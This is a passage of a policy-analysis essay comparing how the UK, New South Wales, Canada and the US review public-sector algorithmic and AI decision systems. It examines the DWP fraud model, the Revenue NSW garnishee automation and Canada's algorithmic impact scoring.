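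The questionnaire in the Government Digital Service's *Risk and Importance Framework* came closer to real oversight. It asked whether AI would be a significant part of decision-making, including by making recommendations to a human. A "yes" ruled out a low rating, so the question could identify a risky system that cost little, as long as it was above the spending threshold. But a team building something like Robodebt could have truthfully answered "no", since its software only did arithmetic. The scheme's size might have raised its rating anyway.

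The questionnaire also asked whether the main users of a new digital service needed special care or protection because of age, disability or risk of abuse, but it didn't ask this about "platforms", a category that included data analysis programmes. A fraud model running in the background would probably have counted as a platform, so its builders could have completed the form without considering whether the people the model scored were vulnerable. No question in any category asked what would happen to someone if the system made a mistake about them.

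The government loosened the questionnaire before it abolished the control. Under CDDO's *Risk and importance framework* of October 2024, any service costing between £100,000 and £10 million a year rated at least medium. By March 2025, a service with a whole-life cost below £20 million rated low on cost. A service costing £1 million a year for ten years would therefore have dropped from medium to low. The change log for the Government Digital Service's *Digital and technology spend control version 6* (2025) also records the removal of a question asking whether the team had defined user needs or planned any research, but the AI question stayed the same.

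### What the approval figures can tell us

The evidence for abolition came from *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025), by the Office for Value for Money, a Treasury unit. Between January and October 2025, the digital reviewers received about 2,400 cases, or 12 a day. They approved about 1,900 of these (79 per cent) without conditions, and 757 approvals took a day or less.

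The approval rate alone cannot show whether reviewers approved projects without real scrutiny or departments had prepared them well. The Office for Value for Money believes that departments had prepared well. Specialists inside a department would approve a project, then specialists in the same field at the centre of government would approve it again, which the Office calls a "double tick".

HM Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) provides some support for this. The review team surveyed or interviewed a few dozen officials and outside experts and held workshops with 35 more people. Many complained about the paperwork needed for small changes to existing programmes, but they blamed much of it on their own departments' internal checks, which they often thought excessive. Departments that check too much are unlikely to be sending unchecked proposals to the centre. But they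 may have built those checks because they knew an outsider would read their proposals, in which case ending outside review could weaken the internal checks too.

The 79 per cent is also an average over very different cases. Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,400 were low-risk and all of them received unconditional approval. Only 300 of the other 800, or 38 per cent, would then have received it, and the review would have been quite demanding for the riskier cases. If reviewers had instead given unconditional approval to 79 per cent of the high-risk cases as well, it would be hard to argue that the risk rating had focused their attention.

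Separate approval rates for low, medium and high-risk cases would do much to settle this, as would the text of the conditions, which would show how many concerned the people a system would affect. The Office did not publish these rates or the number of such conditions, nor did it say how many of the remaining 500 or so cases were rejected.

A better test would compare projects on either side of the threshold. Central review covered public services costing £110,000 but not those costing £90,000. If both groups later had similar rates of failure and complaint, the review probably added little. An unusually large number of projects priced at £99,000 would suggest that departments were avoiding review.

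The Office's other examples raise the same problem. Departments needed Cabinet Office approval to pay a contractor more than £1,000 a day, and in 2024 the Cabinet Office approved all 246 requests, sometimes after asking for more information. The control may still have saved money by leading departments to bargain contractors down to, say, £990 a day, but those contracts would not be among the 246 requests.

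The delays are better documented. Eight linked programmes at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, faced up to 40 central approval and assurance points between them. One had to wait at least two months after finishing negotiations with its supplier before it could award the contract. The housing ministry's £10 million spending limit meant that 94 per cent of its activity needed Treasury approval in 2023–24, which often added six weeks or more. The Office found "no evidence for value added" by these approvals, though it doesn't describe how it looked for any.

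The High Speed 2 (HS2) railway is stronger evidence against approval gates. Its decisions passed through the company building the line, the transport department, an independent project review, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. This process could take nine months and change little, and according to the Office it "failed to prevent poor outcomes". But cost-based gates are designed to catch huge, expensive projects like HS2, so it is weak evidence about how they work for cheap software.

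### What replaced it

Since 1 April 2026, departments have approved most of their own digital spending. Under the Government Digital Service's *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), they must list any digital work with a whole-life cost above £5 million in the pipeline, a shared record that central reviewers can see. They need Treasury consent only if the spending exceeds their delegated limit or is "novel, contentious or repercussive" ("repercussive" spending sets an expensive precedent for other public bodies).

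Departments can commit large sums without Treasury approval. Before the reform, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could commit up to £170 million of day-to-day spending or £163 million of capital spending on its own, and the Office for Value for Money expected most departments' limits to rise.

Three invented projects at a department with limits like DWP's show what changed.

| Project | Until 31 March 2026 | From 1 April 2026 |
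|---|---|---|
| £300,000 public website where AI recommends who gets a grant | Needs approval; cannot be rated low | Department decides; need not go on the pipeline |
| £3 million internal model that flags benefit claims | Needs approval; cannot be rated low | Department decides; need not go on the pipeline |
| £60 million laptop order | Needs approval; rated at least medium | Department decides; must go on the pipeline |

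The central reviewers will now hear about the laptops but may never hear about the two AI systems, unless somebody decides that one of them is novel or contentious. One could count as novel, since the Government Digital Service's example of novel spending is AI in an organisation with no in-house expertise in it. But a department that has already built one fraud model has gained some expertise, so its second will look less novel even if it affects ten times as many people. Spending counts as contentious if it might attract criticism from Parliament, the public or the media, but officials can't predict criticism of a fault they haven't noticed.

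The government argues that the change will speed up decisions and make accountability clearer. The Office for Value for Money estimated that the Treasury's chief secretary, the minister in charge of public spending, had considered about 200 approvals worth less than £1 million each in one year. It expected about 55 per cent fewer spending decisions to reach that minister, and HMRC's 40 approval points to fall to two. Responsibility would rest with each department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, and Lord Macpherson, who used to run the Treasury, both welcomed the plan. The accountability argument is a good one, because when several bodies have approved a system that goes wrong, each can blame the others.

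The new guidance also tells departments' reviewers to check that AI projects follow the government's transparency standard for algorithms and its AI playbook, which covers lawful and ethical use. The old control's policy mentioned neither.

But those reviewers now work for the department that wants the system. That arrangement worked badly in Australia, where the only legal opinion supporting Robodebt came from inside a department that needed a favourable opinion. The Government Digital Service has said it will not prescribe how departments conduct their reviews, and it warned them that staff may think the end of the control means they no longer need a review.

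The centre will also receive less information. CDDO's *Digital and technology spend controls version 5*, an earlier edition of the rules, had no minimum cost for the pipeline, so that reviewers could spot work that was cheap but "disproportionately complex or risky". The new £5 million minimum removes that protection. The long questionnaire, which included a question about AI in decision-making, has also gone.

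The Treasury may lack the expertise to judge the few cases that still reach it. The 2025 review of digital spending found that the Treasury's spending teams needed more technical support to assess digital bids. The Government Digital Service is supposed to provide that support.

In *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026), a letter to accounting officers, HM Treasury promised closer scrutiny of departments' internal committees and data in exchange for fewer individual approvals. It can also temporarily reimpose controls on a department that performs badly. The Treasury tells accounting officers to judge value for money against ministers' objectives, so wrongly refused payments could still count as savings.

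Parliament will need better information to hold accounting officers responsible. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) concluded that data on digital spending was too poor for the government to make informed decisions or hold people to account. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State, who had welcomed the spending reforms, told the committee there was no particularly comprehensive map of this spending. Past attempts to make one had taken so long that the people responsible were reluctant to repeat them every year.

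### A cheap model that scores a million people

The new arrangements are based on the assumption that the projects most in need of outside review are usually expensive. A model the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to look for fraud is a useful test of that assumption.

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance if they can't pay their bills while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions once required them to attend an interview first. Applications later moved online, and the National Audit Office reported in 2020 that fraudsters had made about 100,000 claims in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million.

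DWP's response included a machine-learning model, which *Fraud and error* (Brackwell, 2025) dates to May 2022. The model, trained on the outcomes of past requests, estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model's entry in the public register of algorithms, high-scoring requests go to a member of staff, mixed with requests from a control group. The staff member decides whether to pay, without seeing the score or knowing that the model made the referral.

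The model's cost is not public. When a reporter asked, DWP did not clarify whether the savings had exceeded the cost (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The nearest figure is about £70 million over three years for all of DWP's advanced analytics (UKAuthority, *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*). Even that total would fall well within the department's old delegated limits. The register entry lists no outside supplier, so there may have been no contract for a procurement check to cover.

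DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch based partly on internal documents, puts the number of people the model scores at around a million a year.

Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the model had saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Unless the model cost more than these direct savings, it cost less than £5 million over the same period, and a new system like it could fall near or below the pipeline's minimum.

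Schofield argued that DWP's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more fraud. DWP estimated fraud on advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. Because these ranges overlap so much, fraud may have fallen a lot or not at all, and DWP doesn't measure it directly by checking a random sample of advances.

### Who gets flagged

DWP also says that the model is about three times better at identifying fraud risk than a control group sample. How impressive this is depends on how common fraud is. At the top of the official range, fraud and error accounted for £60 million of the £800 million paid, or 7.5 per cent. If staff rejected randomly chosen requests at that rate, then

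share of flagged requests that staff reject = 3 × 7.5% = 22.5%

and more than three-quarters of the people the model flagged would be entitled to their money. With about 2,300 rejections a year, it would be flagging roughly 10,000 requests, of which staff would approve 8,000. This is only a rough guide, since the official estimate covers money already paid and not requests that staff turned down. DWP withholds the real number of referrals. If fraud is rarer than 7.5 per cent, the share of false alarms is higher.

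DWP's fairness analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), measures how often the model flags each group and how often staff then reject that group's flagged requests. DWP considers the result good when groups that are flagged more often also have their flagged requests rejected more often.

The model flagged claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and staff rejected more of the younger group's flagged requests, so DWP was satisfied. The model also flagged the other age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, but staff rejected fewer of their flagged requests. DWP conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". It was also more likely to flag foreign nationals than UK nationals, although staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates.

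The nationality result is less damning than it sounds, because flags were about as likely to be right for foreign nationals as for British nationals. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects EU citizens' rights in Britain, reviewed confidential material and was satisfied that the model did not use nationality as an input (IMA, 2026). The model could still have picked up nationality indirectly from other details of a claim. The age result is harder to defend, since the model flagged some age groups more often and was wrong about them more often.

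The method can also miss bias in staff decisions because it assumes those decisions are correct. If staff wrongly reject too many young claimants, and the model learns from similar past decisions, both measures rise together and DWP counts this as a good result. Age was also the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others, such as race and disability. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built "algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination".

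DWP concluded there were "minimal concerns" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. It later wrote to the committee about the model's performance in DWP's *Universal Credit advances model effectiveness assessment* (2026).

None of this shows that the model has done serious harm. Flagged requests that staff approved were delayed by a median of one day, although that can matter to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by Foxglove, another campaign group, found that the score does not appear to control what caseworkers decide. It does affect whose requests they examine. The published figures don't show how many of the 7,000 rejected requests were honest.

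The model shows that inexpensive software can affect payments to around a million people a year. One example can't establish how closely cost and risk are related across government. That would require data on the price and reach of many systems. The public register is the natural place to look for it.

### The public register of algorithms

The register consists of records that public bodies publish under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Ministers introduced the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory across central government in 2024, although the law doesn't require it. The register was nearly empty until 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports that it grew from 33 records to 125 in the year to April 2026. Only 11 of these mentioned fraud, and the department responsible for the register admitted that public bodies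 had not recorded every system they should have.

DWP's record for the advances model appeared in December 2025, more than three years after the model went into use. The record has no field for cost, and DWP withheld 17 of its fields, including the scale of use, the data behind the model and the model's name. According to Trendall, DWP says this information could help people defraud it. That may be true of the model's inputs, but it's hard to see how a fraudster would benefit from knowing how many requests the model flags. Under "risks and mitigations", DWP repeated its conclusion that there were minimal concerns and named no specific risk.

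Someone who thinks a public body has wrongly withheld information under the Freedom of Information Act can complain and have the decision reviewed. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the register borrows the Act's exemptions but has no such review process, so departments risk "marking their own homework". A budget gate could have provided some enforcement by making further funding conditional on a complete record. Since April 2026, for most projects, only the department itself has been able to impose that condition.

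Members of Parliament can ask for the missing figures, but they do not always get them. In October 2026 one asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and how the results differed between protected groups. DWP replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That wording does not rule out a model that refers requests to staff for review, and the answer included no figures for any group.

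IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that by November 2026 DWP was testing another model, this time to choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims under the existing programme by March 2025, so even software with a small budget could again affect many people.

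## Risk questionnaires that trigger review in New South Wales and Canada

A cheap model that scores a million people will fall below a review threshold based on price. The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) and the Canadian federal government try to catch such systems with risk questionnaires. Officials report what a system does and whom it affects, and their answers determine how much scrutiny it gets.

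### The bank accounts that Revenue NSW emptied

Revenue NSW collects unpaid fines for the state. It can issue garnishee orders, which make a bank hand over money from a debtor's account with no warning to the debtor. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), a case study attached to a report to the state parliament, describes how the agency automated these orders. One program stored the records of people with overdue fines, and another applied business rules to those records to choose whom to pursue and what action to take. Every night the agency sent the major banks a file with thousands of names, and the banks looked for matching accounts to take money from. Revenue NSW issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19.

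The Ombudsman began hearing from people whose balance had dropped to zero. Some had no income other than welfare payments. At first neither they nor the Ombudsman knew that software was issuing the orders. Revenue NSW began protecting a minimum balance in August 2016 (A$523.10 by 2021), and in September 2018 it added a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people and exempt them.

Those repairs did not fix the legal flaw. Under the state's Fines Act, an authorised official has to be "satisfied" that enforcement is allowed and then "may" make an order, which leaves the official a choice. Barristers advising the Ombudsman concluded that the automated process was unlawful from early 2016 to March 2019 because no official had done this reasoning. The Ombudsman had formally suggested that Revenue NSW get expert legal advice. When the Ombudsman's office checked later, the agency had not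 consulted outside lawyers or its own department's lawyers.

In March 2019 Revenue NSW added a staff member to the process, who looked at a traffic-light summary of a large batch of cases and approved the orders if every light was green. The barristers doubted that approving a batch because of a green light counted as making a decision. According to the NSW Government's summary, the Ombudsman later found the system unlawful up to March 2019 and "wrong" for another three years because the people approving orders did not have complete information.

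### From a cost trigger to a risk trigger

The state's AI assurance framework took effect in March 2022. iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* reported its release weeks after the Ombudsman's findings. NSW had adopted an AI ethics policy in 2020, so the debt scandal may have added urgency to work already under way.

Agencies had to assess every bespoke AI system themselves, from the first idea to handover and periodically after that. They had to send the assessment to a new review body, now the AI Review Committee, if the project cost more than A$5 million or drew on the Digital Restart Fund, the state's A$2.1 billion fund for digital projects. Assessments of other projects also had to go to the committee if the agency judged the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) to be mid-range or higher. Widely available commercial products were exempt.

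It isn't clear that these rules would have covered the garnishee system as Revenue NSW first built it, since it ran on fixed business rules. The model the agency added later to protect vulnerable people was the part that was most clearly AI.

The A$5 million threshold had little to do with harm. Laura Christie, head of Digital NSW, the state's technology office, said in evidence published by the NSW Parliament that her team already ran an investment gateway for the Treasury at that level. For cheaper projects, the outcome depended on the agency's own risk rating. Abigail Boyd, a member of the parliament, said police officials had told her they had done no bias testing on a facial recognition tool, although American examples of the technology had shown racial bias. She asked whether the police had simply assessed the tool themselves and "ticked it off", and the department that ran the framework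 suggested she ask the police.

The government changed the trigger in 2024. According to the NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, projects above A$5 million would go to the committee only if they were also "higher risk". Other projects had to go if their risk was still high or greater after every safeguard, according to the Australian Government Architecture, a federal guide to digital policy. The old trigger for cheaper projects was mid-range risk, so the change sent the committee fewer projects of both kinds. Digital NSW also built the AI assessment into the investment gateway and began treating generative AI as higher risk.

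The 2026 version dropped cost as a condition for review by the committee. Agencies now answer 16 questions, including how autonomously the system acts, what data it uses and what kind of decision it influences. A built-in formula turns the answers into a rating, and agencies must refer anything rated high or critical. The rating measures intrinsic risk, before any safeguards. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped calibrate the scoring.

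| Version | What goes to the committee | Who sets the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Projects over A$5 million or paid for by the Digital Restart Fund; others at mid-range residual risk or above | The agency, after safeguards |
| 2024 | Projects over A$5 million that are higher risk; others at high residual risk or above | The agency, after safeguards |
| 2026 | Anything at high or critical intrinsic risk | A formula, before safeguards |

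Suppose an agency wants a A$400,000 chatbot to help people apply for housing assistance. Its staff think the chatbot is risky but conclude that a planned filter on its answers would leave only a low risk. Under the 2022 and 2024 rules, they could have launched it without talking to the committee. The 2026 formula doesn't count the planned filter, so the chatbot goes to review. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* uses a very similar chatbot as its example of a high-risk system.

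Measuring risk before taking safeguards into account closes a loophole. Under the older rules, an agency could avoid review by promising safeguards, even though part of a reviewer's job is to judge whether such promises are any good.

### A dozen reviews, all with changes

In its first year the committee passed a dozen assessments, and all the projects needed changes to pass, according to Brookes in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*. The projects included health and emergency service projects and a facial matching tool to speed up background checks on people who work with children.

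Changes in all dozen reviews are a better sign than an approval rate, because they suggest that the reviewers read the papers and found something to object to. How much better depends on what the changes were. Requiring an agency to test a facial matching tool on different ethnic groups could prevent wrongful matches, but asking for a clearer paragraph about privacy would prevent very little harm. The government does not appear to have published the changes, a later count of reviews, or any case in which the committee advised an agency to abandon a project.

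The most complete public account of a reviewed project is about cameras that detect drivers without seatbelts. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) says this project was among the first to go to the committee. The software scans images from more than 100 million trips and flags possible offences. At least three people check each one before a driver is fined, and the system promptly deletes images that show no offence. Transport for NSW, the agency responsible, recognised early that the law had to change, and parliament amended it in 2023, a year before enforcement began.

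This project differs sharply from the garnishee system, but the auditor's account does not attribute any of these safeguards to the committee. Transport for NSW had already run a similar scheme aimed at drivers using mobile phones and had worked with the Privacy Commissioner, so it may have put the safeguards in place before bringing the project to the committee.

The reviewed projects are also a small share of the total. iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* reports on a survey that found more than 275 tools that agencies were using or planned to launch within three years, and describes that count as probably conservative. Not all of these tools use AI, and many may be harmless. But if a quarter of them rated high or critical, the committee would face about 69 reviews, nearly six years' work at its first-year pace. This backlog is more worrying because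 every project that experts examined in the first year needed changes, so some of the projects they never saw probably did too, even though the first dozen were unusually expensive or risky.

### Advice that agencies may decline

Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* describes the committee's guidance as advisory, "with agencies retaining full decision-making authority and accountability". Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, chairs the committee. Most of the other listed members come from universities, business or non-profit organisations, but Christie and an assistant police commissioner are also listed.

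Leaving the decision with the agency makes it clear who is responsible, which was one of Britain's arguments for ending its spending control. Advice can also influence an agency without a veto. The 2022 framework required agencies to record their reasons for rejecting a recommendation, and an official may reconsider ignoring a warning about vulnerable people if she has to explain why in writing. An auditor or a court could later ask to see that record.

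Agencies would probably accept easy improvements from an advisory committee but resist advice that threatens the project itself. Revenue NSW responded this way to the Ombudsman, which has more formal authority than the committee. The agency accepted most of the Ombudsman's suggestions, including publishing a hardship policy, but not the suggestion to consult a lawyer, which might have required it to stop.

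The investment gateway could give the committee's advice more force if the officials who run it for the Treasury withheld funding until an agency had dealt with the committee's objections. This would work only for projects large enough to pass through the gateway.

### A form that takes less than half an hour

The 2026 questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, according to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*, while its predecessor could take more than 40 hours. The government's announcement gives a time of less than 30 minutes for the new questionnaire.

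A form this short can still be useful, because it only has to sort systems. One short answer to a question about autonomy would have identified the garnishee program, which issued orders overnight without anyone checking them. Higher-risk systems then go through longer work, which in the chatbot example includes a privacy assessment and a legal review. The garnishee system needed a legal review in 2016. The 40-hour form also gave busy teams a strong reason to decide that their spreadsheet didn't count as AI.

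The main danger is that a system is wrongly rated low. With only 16 questions, one wrong answer can matter a great deal, and low-rated systems do not go to the committee, so an independent expert is unlikely to notice the mistake. For example, a team might honestly report that its software only "supports" a human decision when the human approves whatever the software suggests. The government could check for such mistakes by re-scoring a random sample of low-rated systems each year. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, from techpartner.news, reports that agencies must register all their AI uses on a central platform, so the government now has a list to sample from.

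That list may be incomplete. The Audit Office examined ten agencies that use a lot of AI or could benefit from it. Four kept registers that listed only the AI they had assessed, so any unassessed system would be missing. Most of the ten did not centrally track what they spent on AI, which would have made an A$5 million threshold hard to enforce. Of 15 projects the auditors selected, 13 had gone through the framework, and the other two had started before it existed.

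The largest gap is older systems, which agencies need not reassess under the 2026 form if they haven't changed much since their last evaluation, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. The Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* (2025) examined how one agency treats people who can't pay. The auditors found that Revenue NSW had not revisited its risk assessments for the garnishee system since 2023, and that no rule obliged it to reassess its tools against the state's framework, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*. In 2026 the auditors told agencies to assess all the AI systems that require it, including existing ones, by June 2027.

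### Canada's directive

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, oversees federal spending and administration and also sets the rules for automated decision-making. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states what departments must do before they use software to make, or help make, decisions about people. It took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments built, bought or significantly modified after April 2020.

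The directive covers simple rules as well as machine learning. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers a system even if the system only gives an officer a score or a summary and the officer makes the final decision. About 97 institutions have to comply. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under the law that created it, and the directive also excludes national security systems. A department that can't meet a requirement can ask a central technology board for an exception.

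The guide would probably have covered a system like Robodebt. A determined team could have argued otherwise, because the guide leaves out software that merely automates calculations or applies clear legal criteria, and income averaging is a calculation. But it was not the calculation that Australian law prescribed, and it replaced the inquiries a compliance officer used to make. The guide also lists data matching for an officer among the activities it covers.

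The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase, complete it again before launch to check that it matches the finished system, and publish the result. It must also consult its lawyers at the concept stage. The Government of Canada's updated questionnaire begins by asking why the team wants to automate, and the possible answers include reducing a backlog and lowering costs. Those were the main reasons for Robodebt, so a reviewer might learn a lot from the answer.

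### How the score works

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points, which means 62 or more, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw score:

current score = raw score, if the safeguard score is 61 or less

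current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the safeguard score is 62 or more

percentage = current score ÷ 169

A result of up to 25 per cent puts the system at Level I (little or no impact). Level II (moderate) runs from 26 to 50 per cent, Level III (high) runs from 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) starts at 76.

A hypothetical system recommends whether to cut off someone's disability benefit. Its team answers every question and scores 90 risk points and 55 safeguard points.

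| What the team does | Risk points | Safeguard points | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Answers everything | 90 | 55 | 90 | 53% | III |
| Answers "unknown" to three questions worth 3 points each | 81 | 55 | 81 | 48% | II |
| Answers everything and adds safeguards worth 7 points | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |

The second row follows from the instruction that a team must choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer, so missing information makes a system look safer. The repeat assessment before launch should correct this if the team has found the answers by then.

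In the third row, the team's extra work has no effect on the level as the safeguard score rises from zero to 61, but the next point cuts the raw score by 15 per cent. That cut moves any system with between 87 and 99 risk points from Level III to Level II. Under the 2023 text of the directive, the department would have much less to do at Level II.

| Duty | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | A person must decide |
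| Information for the public | A plain-language notice | A notice and published documentation of how the system works |
| Staff training | Written documentation | Documentation and completed courses |
| Approval to operate | None | The deputy head, the department's most senior official |

So a department could be allowed to let software cut off benefits without a human decision if it improved its audit trail and privacy protections. Those improvements are worthwhile, but they don't replace a person who notices that a claimant is in hospital.

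Adding up the points also dilutes the effect of severe harm on the rating. The 20 questions about a system's impact on people are worth 52 points, and the one about the type of decision 8. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them would score 60 points, or 36 per cent. The maximum 22 points for project risk would bring it to 49 per cent, still Level II. In practice it would also get points for using personal data, and many such systems would reach Level III. But simple software that uses a few tidy records can ruin someone's finances, and this formula tends to rate it below a complicated system that does less damage. Britain's abolished spending control avoided the problem by basing the rating on the worst answer.

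A system must score roughly 128 of the 169 points to reach Level IV, or about 150 if the department has earned the safeguard deduction. Only Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, so the ministers who control spending would decide on very few systems.

A machine-learning tool for managing employment insurance work fell at the low end of the scale. The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an older version of the form, gave the tool a raw score of 30 and rated it Level I. At that level, the department did not need to involve an outside expert or notify the public, and the tool could make decisions without direct human involvement.

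### What the reviews of the directive found

For some time, departments published very few assessments. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted five since the directive took effect. They worked for the Treasury Board Secretariat, but their report did not represent the government's official view. They attributed the low number partly to the pandemic and the exemption for older systems, and thought many institutions might not have known about the directive.

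They also found gaps in the rules. The directive did not protect federal employees, although departments were using AI in hiring. Departments had to consult outside experts about systems at Level II and above, but they did not have to get the findings before launch or publish them. The directive was unclear about when departments had to release their assessments, and it did not require them to explain why automation was a good idea. The 2023 version fixed several of these problems by covering internal services and requiring departments to publish the assessment and the expert review before launch.

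The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that, before a system's launch, a senior official in the department send the Secretariat a signed summary of how it met the requirements. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. This was proposed as a new duty five years after the directive took effect, which suggests that the Secretariat had been relying on departments to comply without asking them to confirm it. The review also proposed banning some uses, such as police action based only on a predicted crime score, and requiring a senior official to approve systems at Levels I and II.

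The government then amended the directive and the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the main changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring. The questionnaire grew from 51 risk questions to 65.

It is still hard to tell how many systems lack an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a public list that began with 409 systems. The directive doesn't apply to many of them because they don't make or support decisions about people, so dividing the number of assessments by 409 would exaggerate the gap. It would help to link each entry to its assessment, as the law professor Teresa Scassa proposed before the launch. She noted that assessments are supposed to be on the government's open data portal, "and some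 are" (Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*).

### Chinook and the edge of the directive

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a tool called Chinook to process visa applications. Chinook gathers details from many applications into a spreadsheet-like view so that officers don't have to open each file in the department's slow main system. IRCC long treated Chinook as exempt from the directive, saying that it contained no AI and that officers made every decision.

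IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that a December 2020 study of overseas offices found an efficiency gain of 18 to 30 per cent from Chinook, partly because officers spent less time reviewing each application. If the gain refers to applications per hour, officers spent 15 to 23 per cent less time on each one. Some of the time saved had been spent waiting for screens to load, but the rest might have been spent reading material such as a letter from an applicant's employer. A summary that leaves out such a letter can influence a refusal even if it doesn't recommend one.

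IRCC's argument looks weak under the current guide, which covers tools that present information from several sources to an officer or summarise a client's details, whether or not they use AI. IRCC had a better argument about timing, because it developed Chinook in 2018 and the directive covers older systems only if a department significantly modifies them.

The parliamentary committee on immigration recommended more oversight, and by February 2024 IRCC was conducting an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of Chinook. IRCC now interprets its duties more broadly, and its *Question Period Note* says that it assesses all automated systems that support officers' decisions, "whether these systems use AI or not". Members of Parliament obtained an assessment that the questionnaire could not have triggered, because a team that believes its tool is outside the directive never fills out the questionnaire.

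### Has the Treasury Board ever withheld money?

The Treasury Board can act against departments that ignore the directive. The 2023 text allows any measure that the Financial Administration Act permits, and the government's compliance framework ranges from extra training to financial penalties for officials and limits on an institution's authority. But Bitar and colleagues reported that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive, and there appears to be no public record since then of the Treasury Board withholding money from a department for ignoring it.

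That could mean that departments comply, or that officials settle problems quietly before anyone considers a penalty. The five assessments in the early years and the later proposal for compliance reports make it more likely that the Secretariat often didn't know who was complying. A finance ministry can't withhold money over a missing assessment if it doesn't know the system exists. It could address this by asking for the assessment whenever a department requests funding for a system, as the American budget office did with privacy assessments two decades ago. It would still miss systems that departments pay for from their ordinary budgets.

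### Who can say no

| | New South Wales (2026 form) | Canada (2023 text, current scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills in the form | The agency that wants the system | The department that wants the system |
| Who sets the rating | A formula, from 16 answers | A formula, from 106 answers |
| Who checks | The AI Review Committee, at high or critical risk | At least one expert chosen by the department, from Level II |
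| Who can refuse | The agency | The department's own head at Level III; the Treasury Board at Level IV |

New South Wales has the better reviewers, because the members of its standing committee see many projects and don't depend on any one agency for their next job. A Canadian department chooses its own expert, and the directive allows it to hire a contractor. But Canada makes more of the review public. Departments have to publish the assessment and at least a summary of the expert's findings, which journalists and lawyers can compare with the running system.

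Neither New South Wales nor Canada gives an outsider the power to stop an ordinary high-risk system. A Canadian deputy head can refuse a Level III system, but is also responsible for the backlog the system is meant to clear. The two arrangements would work well together if a finance ministry read a standing committee's published advice before releasing money for any high-risk system, regardless of its cost.

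Such a veto would also make the questionnaire less reliable. Teams lose little by answering candidly when a high rating leads only to advice, but if a high rating could end their project, some would look for answers that keep the score down. US agencies face the same temptation when they decide whether their own systems count as high-impact. A government that attached a veto to the score would therefore need somebody outside the agency to check the answers.

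## The United States deadline for high-impact federal AI

In Canada and New South Wales, a formula turns an agency's answers into a risk rating. US federal agencies instead use their own judgment to decide whether their systems are risky, under rules written by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB is the White House's budget office, so it is unusually well placed to make funding depend on safeguards.

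In April 2025 OMB gave agencies a year to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI or stop using it. When the deadline arrived on 3 April 2026, agencies withdrew a few systems and documented many others. They also decided that some systems weren't high-impact after all.

### What OMB asked for

The requirement is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that OMB numbered M-25-21. Much of the memorandum is about getting agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced M-24-10, a March 2024 Biden administration memorandum that divided risky AI into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses.

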